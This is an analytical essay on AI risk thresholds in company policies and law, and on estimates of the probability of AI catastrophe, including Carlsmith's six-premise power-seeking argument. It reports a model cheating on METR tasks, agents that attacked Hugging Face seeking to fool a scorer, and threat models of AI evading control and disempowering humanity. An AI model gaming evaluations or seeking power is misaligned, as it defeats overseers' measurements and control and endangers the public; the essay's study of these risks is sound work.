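| 50 | 1 in 50,000 | 10 |

Nobody knows the number of attempts, so it is also uncertain where to put the threshold. The calculation is still useful because it shows what a company has to assume to defend its choice. A company that picks 50 is assuming that attempts are rare, or that its safeguards will stop most of them.

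Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds would also make it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after it has seen the results, and would help it spend its safety budget consistently across hazards. But they warn that a strict numerical limit rewards companies for producing low risk estimates. So until the estimates become more reliable, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

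Companies have mostly not taken up the idea. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 of them promised to set thresholds for intolerable dangers, which they could base on capabilities, risk estimates or other measures. When Stelling and colleagues later assessed 12 companies' frameworks, every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

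### When a score is close to the threshold

Even a precise threshold is hard to apply when the test is small. If the threshold is 50% success on some dangerous task and a model succeeds in 9 of 20 trials, its score of 45% is below the threshold, but the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 66%. With 90 successes in 200 trials, the interval still includes 50%, at about 38% to 52%. Showing that the model is below the threshold takes something like 450 successes in 1,000 trials, which gives an interval of 42% to 48%.

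What a developer should do after 9 successes in 20 depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer must add safeguards if the rule requires them for any model not shown to be below the threshold, but not if the rule requires them only for models shown to be above it. Two companies could therefore publish the same threshold and obtain the same result, but only one would have to add safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic adopted the stricter rule, requiring a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

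A developer can also add a margin by acting at a lower score. The table compares acting at 10 successes in 20 with acting at 6, for one model whose true success rate is above the 50% threshold and another whose rate is below it.

| Rule | Chance of missing a model with a true rate of 60% | Chance of acting on a model with a true rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Act at 10 successes | 13% | 24% |
| Act at 6 successes | 0.2% | 87% |

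The margin almost eliminates missed dangers, but the developer will usually add safeguards to the weaker model too. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how burdensome the safeguards are and how much harm a missed model could do. Repeated testing can also undo the protection if the developer reports only the lowest score. With three tests of the stronger model, the chance of missing it under the first rule rises from 13% to 34%. The developer should fix the number of trials in advance and report them all.

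These calculations account only for chance, but a developer may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. If a model succeeds in 45% of single attempts, and a user can make two independent attempts and keep the one that works, the success rate is about 70%. In reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques of this kind, though it thought the resulting underestimate was probably small.

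In other cases, evaluators must decide what counts as success. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The time horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours under an intermediate treatment. If a policy required stronger safeguards at 40 hours, about one working week, whether the model had crossed the threshold would depend on how evaluators scored the cheating.

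More trials would not remove this disagreement. If a model attempts 100 tasks, completes 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the rest, its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if those 20 tasks are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. An employer who wants reliable work should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about loss of control has a reason to count it separately, because finding a forbidden way to reach a goal is part of the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were looking for ways to fool a scorer.

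### What developers did when the tests were inconclusive

Anthropic has usually acted before it was sure that a model had passed a threshold, and says it introduced the relevant safeguards as a precaution. In May 2025, for example, it activated its "ASL-3" safeguards, which include filters to block dangerous requests and answers, mainly because of chemical and biological weapons. A threshold can work this way under uncertainty, and Anthropic could afford it because the safeguards' cost was reasonable.

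Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known kinds of weapon and people with basic technical training, and Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections in place for it. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, even though it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards.

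The two statements are compatible because CB-2 requires more than uplift. Under the wording Anthropic adopted in May 2026, the model must be able to replace the experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-funded team would have to be able to do with the model what otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. If the team still needed such a specialist, a model could make it much faster and more successful without crossing the threshold.

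Anthropic changed the threshold's wording two weeks before it published the result for Mythos 5, saying the new version better matched the danger it was worried about. A definition based on the main barrier to an attack is easier to connect to harm than one based on "help" in general, and the timing does not show that Anthropic moved the threshold to suit the model. Outsiders cannot tell from the result alone how much it depended on the new wording, but assessing the model against both versions would show this.

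The larger revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected, and it says this left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Its other two reasons were that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. As an example, it cited RAND's conclusion that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need government help.

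Under its old policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the danger from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second list alone. It reasons that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. This is a serious argument, similar to the case in which holding back a model does little good because a rival releases an equally dangerous one. But the argument is about what competitors will do, whereas ambiguous tests are a reason for better tests or wider margins and do not by themselves justify making a commitment depend on anyone else.

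OpenAI faced the same problem with cyberattacks. Its Preparedness Framework has a "High" level and a "Critical" level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cyber, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, it named Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited access to the full abilities to a small group of testers.

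"Cannot rule out" is a weak claim, since a developer could make it whether the probability is 2% or 90%. It worked as a trigger here because OpenAI attached an action to it more than three weeks before reaching a firm conclusion. The case also shows that crossing a threshold does not necessarily stop a release, even at a level called Critical. How well the public is protected then depends on how well the safeguards work, which a test of the model's abilities cannot measure.

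### Has AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research produced an even closer call in November 2026. The worry is that AI could speed up its own development so much that other dangers arrive before anyone is ready. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. For the second route, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

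"Twice" here means two years' progress in one, not a doubling of how much each researcher gets done. If better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive, while benchmark scores were improving at only 1.9 times the earlier rate. Anthropic had clarified in April that it meant the pace of progress. An evaluator who read the threshold as a doubling of productivity would have thought it was far exceeded, when the measured pace was still just below it.

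METR estimated the figure of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, in an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research. The true rate could therefore be clearly below the threshold or well above it. METR's comparison also doesn't exactly match the one in the policy, because its baseline is the period before October 2025, when AI may already have been contributing.

People who examined the evidence disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic danger from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's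 report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from METR's later findings that it had been crossed. Given an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical meaning, and a safeguard should not depend on it.

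On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. One day earlier, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that the model did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Zinner points out that acting on expectations has an advantage, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them has already happened. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic had also admitted that it once recognised an acceleration only afterwards.

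The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Secrecy is only part of the problem, since METR found that even people who could read the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

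Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to plans such as recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic must also get an outside review of any report on a model above the threshold if it has heavily redacted the public version. Meeting the threshold does not automatically stop development.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that later that month Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Dario Amodei presented the delay as a precaution to meet a higher standard and said no incident had prompted it. A company can therefore do more than its thresholds require, but nobody outside the company could have predicted this delay from the policy.

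### Thresholds in law

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to define tiers of danger for each systemic risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, though they may also use risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. When deciding whether a danger is acceptable, developers must add a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that underestimate its abilities and safeguards that people get around.

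The Code does not set the size of the margin. It also lets developers express the probability and severity of harm in words, numbers or a mixture, such as a score of "moderate", a table that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", or a range of percentages and of damage in euros. A regulator cannot tell what probability "moderate" stands for, and the same is true of "very low" in Anthropic's assessments. Asking each developer to describe the evidence that would change "moderate" to "high" would make the rating easier to check without requiring an exact probability.

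California's SB 53 specifies the severity of harm in numbers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose such a risk.

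The law thus sets only half of a risk threshold, because it states how bad the harm must be but gives no maximum probability, only the word "material". Counting deaths per incident can also give odd results. If a model contributed to 40 deaths in each of 100 separate incidents, 4,000 people would die without any one incident reaching the limit. The single-incident requirement also excludes gradual harms.

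The word "foreseeable" excludes harms that nobody could have foreseen, which are cases of ignorance. This is fair to the developer but leaves the public unprotected against those harms. The word could cover what a company did foresee or what a careful company would have foreseen. Under the first reading, a company could reduce its duties by not looking for new hazards. The second gives it a reason to look, but a court would have to decide how specific the foresight must be. For example, before 2025 a careful developer could foresee that a model might act against its users, but could hardly foresee that training it on insecure code would cause this.

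Enforcement depends heavily on what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A promise to pause at a stated score creates a clear test of compliance, so breaking it is much easier to prove than breaking a promise to "consider appropriate measures". The law may therefore discourage companies from making the precise commitments that would make it effective.

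### Thresholds in each of Stirling's conditions

Under risk, a score can mark a change in harm. For common online fraud, analysts could compare models' scores with later losses. If models scoring 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% were followed by annual losses of $11 million, $12 million, $19 million and $31 million, a threshold between 40% and 60% would be reasonable. If the losses were instead $15 million, $11 million, $22 million and $14 million, the score would predict losses poorly, and no threshold based on it would help. Even a score that predicts losses well will do so only while criminals and their victims behave much as before.

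Under uncertainty, people can still use a threshold to decide when to act, but it needs a margin for both time and error. A developer might want safeguards ready before models score 50% on a test. If scores rise by five points a month and the safeguards take four months to build, work has to begin when models score 30%. If the test could also underestimate a model by 20 points, work has to begin at 10%. Almost every new model will pass that level, so with a margin this wide the developer might as well require the safeguards for all of them. That may be the right response when the tests are very poor and the safeguards are cheap.

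Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to choose the margin. Its first policy called for a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective computing power, so that tests would give warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic later found that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict with its methods how much warning it had. It replaced the number with informal estimates, which reflected the evidence more honestly but left outsiders without a figure they could check.

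Under ambiguity, somebody must justify the acceptable level as well as measure the model. An accurate test of persuasion, for example, would not settle whether a model above the threshold was manipulating anyone. Even when people agree that something is harmful, they may disagree about how much of it is tolerable. British nuclear regulation deals with this partly by using two limits. Koessler and colleagues report that the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, the operator has to show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

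The choice of limits also involves fairness. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits on the risk to people in schools, hospitals and prisons. A limit on average risk across the whole population would not give these people that extra protection. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits, because doing so means weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much to spend on safety. A developer can supply the forecasts, but it has no special authority to decide how many deaths other people should accept in return for its product.

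Under ignorance, a list of thresholds does not protect against hazards missing from it. A model could score zero on every test for biology, hacking and automated research and still cause harm in some other way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims, one of which is that its threat modelling is sufficient. If that modelling omits an important route to harm, the case has a gap even if the other seven claims are true. Open-ended searches for hazards can reduce this problem but not remove it.

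A threshold based on the computing power used to train a model can help a little under ignorance. Because it does not refer to a particular hazard, it can trigger monitoring and incident reports for a powerful model even when nobody has a specific reason to worry about it. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power a very imperfect measure of danger and recommend it only as a first filter.

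### Do flexible thresholds bind anyone?

The main defence of imperfect thresholds is that they commit people before the pressure to release a model is greatest. A company that has just spent a billion dollars on training has a strong reason to read 9 successes in 20 as good news. If it decided a year earlier that such a result requires more safeguards, an executive who wants to ignore that decision has to explain why. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better filters by making them a condition of launching models, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. This is a self-assessment, and Anthropic may have built some of the safeguards anyway, but the argument does not depend on the threshold being in exactly the right place.

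Public goals can have a similar effect. Anthropic aimed to be at least as good by January 2027 at finding ways around its chemical and biological filters as all the participants in its reward scheme for outside testers. It reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with outsiders' results on its biological filters. The goal had a date and a comparison, so people could have noticed if Anthropic missed it, although Anthropic judged its own success.

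Critics reply that the frameworks leave companies too much freedom over major decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often leave it unclear who makes the final decision. If a commitment allows any behaviour, outsiders have nothing to enforce. The frameworks' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so higher scores were possible.

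In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports a sharper criticism from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who objects that Anthropic's 2026 policy abandons its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot provide enough assurance of safety. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, including strict biological filters and a delay to the Mythos model. These examples are evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue, but they don't resolve Calvin's objection about commitment, because a company that chooses caution today can choose differently under new managers or a tighter budget.

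Anthropic's current policy contains conditional promises. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads the industry in developing a model above the research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic danger is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. These promises do not cover a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be strongest. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in such cases, but it does not promise to.

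Comparing one company with another also allows standards to slip gradually. If ten developers each add a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year, each can truthfully say that it contributes little, but together they create a chance of about 1% a year. If each company in turn accepts 10% more danger than the last, the level rises by 61% after five steps. Anthropic's policy addresses part of this by requiring the company to report the absolute danger as well as its own share, and to get approval from its board and an independent trust when a comparison with competitors is a major factor in a decision to proceed.

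Some flexibility is unavoidable because a fixed test can become useless within months and a fixed list of safeguards can prevent a company from adopting better ones. Developers can still commit to a procedure, as they can for unforeseen failures. Before testing a model, a company could publish how many trials it will run, how it will score cheating, what result will trigger action and who can delay release. If it later changes the threshold, it could report its next model's results against both the old and new thresholds, so that everyone can see whether the model passes only under the new one.

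## What follows for estimates of the probability of doom?

A capability threshold lets a developer act without stating how likely a catastrophe is. Many people who work on AI state a probability anyway, and one such estimate reached a wide audience in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, said he thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported this accurately, but the summary above it changed the period to "this decade", which had little more than four years left.

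Such mistakes are easy to make with P(doom) because people use the label for many different quantities. Two people who both say 10% agree only if they mean the same event by the same date and make the same assumptions about what governments and developers will do before then.

### Which event, by when, and on what condition?

Extinction is the narrowest version of doom. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This includes a future in which billions of people live comfortably but never again control what happens to them. In one of its studies, the Forecasting Research Institute counted only extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for a million years. Someone who is sure that AI will take power, run a booming economy and leave many humans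 alive should answer 100% to the AI Impacts question and 0% to the Forecasting Research Institute's.

Some experts use "catastrophic" for much smaller harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI hazards over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of them a more than 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual output. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites this study alongside the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, didn't seem unreasonable. NDTV gives both definitions, but a reader who remembers only "10%" may think the experts agreed with Hinton.

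Two estimates of 10% can also imply very different levels of danger if they cover different periods. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% probability over ten years would grow to about 54% by 2100, while a 10% probability by 2100 would mean about 1.4% in the next ten years. These figures are illustrative, since the danger is unlikely to be constant and may be greatest when AI first overtakes people.

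*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Hubinger's figure alongside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the probability of extinction at about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because Williams's figure is conditional, it is not his overall p(doom). If he thought there was a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that this would cut the probability to 10%, his overall figure would be 40%.

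### How wording changes the answer

Researchers' answers also depend on the question's wording. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups of AI researchers different versions of the AI Impacts question (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
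| Will they do so within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Will human inability to control AI cause extinction or disempowerment? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Loss of human control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so those outcomes can't be more probable by that route than by all routes combined. Yet the median was 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the broader one. The 2022 survey found the same medians, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine, or some people may have answered as though humans had already lost control. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether the typical researcher believes 5% or 10%.

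Karger and colleagues found a bigger effect in a study of college graduates, which Grace and colleagues cite. The graduates' estimates of the existential danger from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Those who saw the odds of other unlikely events as examples gave much lower estimates. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training might reduce this effect, but they don't rule it out.

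The choice between the median and the mean matters almost as much as the wording. On the first question, the mean was 16% and the median was 5%, because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. A campaigner and a sceptic can therefore cite very different figures from the same answers, both accurately.

Only 15% of the people whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and nobody knows what the others think. The choice of respondents can greatly affect the estimate. As an extreme example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median between 40% and 60% on an adapted version of the question. People who come to a talk on AI and extinction are probably more worried than most. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges to choose from, so some of the difference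 may come from these changes.

### What have forecasters said?

The best-known forecasting exercise is now mainly of historical interest. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Specialists and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The median specialist gave a 6% probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

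The institute then brought people who were worried about AI together with sceptics to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 stayed roughly 20 percentage points apart. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one point on average. That average could mean a small change whatever the answer, or a 5% chance of an answer that would close the whole gap.

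The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% probability, and the worried group 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects such as a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. This suggests that they disagreed less about whether AI could go badly wrong than about how soon and how completely. But the thousand-year question also covers milder outcomes, so the forecasts may be closer because of the longer period, the broader definition or both.

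AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18% for extinction or disempowerment, based on 1,489 answers. The median had doubled since 2023, but the mean had risen by less than two percentage points.

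People's preference for round numbers can explain why the median doubled between the two surveys. Suppose 42 of 100 researchers say 10% or more, the other 58 say 5% or less, and the median is 5%. If nine of the 58 switch to 10%, the median doubles although 91 people haven't changed their minds. The two surveys also had different respondents, so "researchers are twice as worried" would be a poor summary.

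The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures make their main assumption, the speed of AI progress, explicit. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of all people within five years. The median expert put its probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

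| Who answered, and when | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 because of AI | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 because of AI | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment because of AI, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment because of AI, no date | 10% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
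| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

The rows don't form a trend, because the events and the people differ. An expert's 10% estimate is also conditional on rapid progress, so it isn't her overall estimate. If she considered only these two scenarios and gave the rapid one a probability of 25%, her overall estimate would be 4%, and if she gave it 75%, it would be 8%. Two experts can therefore agree on how dangerous each kind of progress is and still have overall estimates that differ by a factor of two, because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

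In the 2026 survey, superforecasters gave a 70% probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% from the experts. But in the earlier tournament, their probability of extinction was only about an eighth of the AI experts'. One possible reason is that they expect AI to cause serious accidents but doubt that any would grow large enough to kill everyone.

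Even specialists can mistake another kind of percentage for a probability. In an earlier round, the institute had asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* recounts that the institute's report first presented this as a probability, and that the institute corrected the wording after critics objected. Someone could be certain that 23 of 100 panellists will choose "rapid" and still think there is almost no chance that progress will have been rapid.

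*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their answer matches the researchers' latest median but does not independently confirm it, because the models learned from human writing, which includes earlier surveys and much argument about p(doom).

### Carlsmith's six premises

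Most survey answers are numbers without explanations. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, explained how he reached his estimate. He split one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
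| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building it safely is much harder than building an unsafe version that still looks attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways nobody intended, and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

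Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't say which premises had changed. Raising the fifth premise from 40% to 80% would be enough, and would mean he had lost confidence in people's ability to recover from a disaster. Raising the first to 85% and the third to 60% would also be enough, and would mean he expected powerful AI to be more likely and harder to make safe. These changes call for different precautions, so the new total is less useful for choosing them than the old table.

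Readers can also replace Carlsmith's figures with their own. AI agents have become far more capable since 2021, and someone who now considers the first premise certain gets 7.9% if she accepts the other five numbers. Raising the third premise from 40% to 60% increases Carlsmith's total by half, to 7.7%, while raising the last from 95% to 100% barely changes it. Research on whether safe systems are much harder to build would therefore affect his estimate more than a debate about whether disempowerment is always bad.

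The product is very sensitive to errors in the same direction. If the probability of every premise is 20 percentage points lower, the product falls to about 0.4%. If each is 20 points higher, capped at 100%, the product rises to about 26%. The higher result is roughly 70 times the lower one, although many people would find a 20-point change in each probability reasonable.

This joint shift is an extreme case. If a separate coin toss decided whether each premise moved up or down, all six would rise only one time in 64, and the average product would be about 4.7%. As with the factors in SaferAI's cyber estimates, real errors may not be independent. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. He added that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

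He also warned that people using this method may struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. The fifth premise, for example, concerns a world where AI systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage while seeking power. Someone who judges it while picturing today's world will probably give too low a figure.

Adding premises can also lower the total artificially, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If an argument has ten premises that each deserve 99%, the conclusion deserves about 90%, but a cautious person who gives each premise 90% will arrive at about 35%. Using fewer premises doesn't solve the problem, since a single premise can combine several things that all have to go wrong. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, but he didn't think the check proved much because he was so used to his original figures.

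A catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. A less sophisticated system might seek power, or someone might build a dangerous one out of curiosity. If the six figures are right, their product is therefore a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, and it leaves out misuse. Carlsmith also worried that his estimate might be biased upward, because visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it.

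### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour resilience over restrictions on AI, think governments should not rely on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom, and that an unsupported number is not an explanation. If they announced an 80% probability that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They consider the ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic and find that each fails for AI.

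An insurer can use past cases to estimate a driver's chance of an accident. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, but that is good enough to set a price. For human extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that no reference class is perfect, but argue that the ones for AI are exceptionally poor.

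A reliable theory can make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroids. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. AI has no equivalent theory, because the outcome depends on inventions and political decisions rather than on a purely physical system. Carlsmith's premises organise the question, but most of the probabilities he assigns to them are his own judgements.

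A forecaster might instead ask people to trust her record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and that exaggerated forecasts of rare events barely affect ordinary scores. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives 1% to an event with a true probability of one in a million, she will nearly always add just 0.0001 to her score. Giving 70% instead of 60% to an ordinary event that happens takes 0.07 off her score, which offsets 700 such exaggerations.

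They calculate that it could take around a hundred million forecasts, or even a trillion, to expose someone who never goes below 1%. This overstates the difficulty, because their two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, and luck on the ordinary ones hides the difference between them. A tester could collect 1,000 independent events to which the forecaster gave 1%. About ten should happen, and if none did, there would be little doubt that she exaggerates. But this would reveal only a general habit. The stronger argument is that success on other questions may not carry over to AI, and testing her on more of those questions cannot settle whether it does.

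Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the AI safety community. Some scoring rules give an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens, which encourages people to report the upper end of what they believe. These are plausible reasons for bias, but they don't show how large it is. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger, but set these aside because they think anyone who wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. That principle is about who should have to justify a policy, so it gives no evidence that the probability is low.

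### Replies from people who make forecasts

Defenders of forecasting, including SaferAI, answer that numbers show where people disagree. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of doom at one in 10,000 and a worried forecaster puts it at 10%. Both then estimate the chance of an AI cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid for a day. The sceptic gives it a 1% chance and says it would raise her p(doom) to one in 1,000, while the worried forecaster gives it 80% and would move only to 10.2%. The attack would shock the sceptic but be roughly what the worried forecaster expected, so they can discuss how likely it is as well as how likely doom is.

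Giving numbers can also expose mistakes. If the sceptic had started at one in a million, her answers would contradict each other, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by one in 1,000 is one in 100,000, ten times her starting figure. Nobody could find this error if she had said only that doom is "very unlikely". The reply is convincing when forecasters give several connected figures, but much less so when they give only one. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

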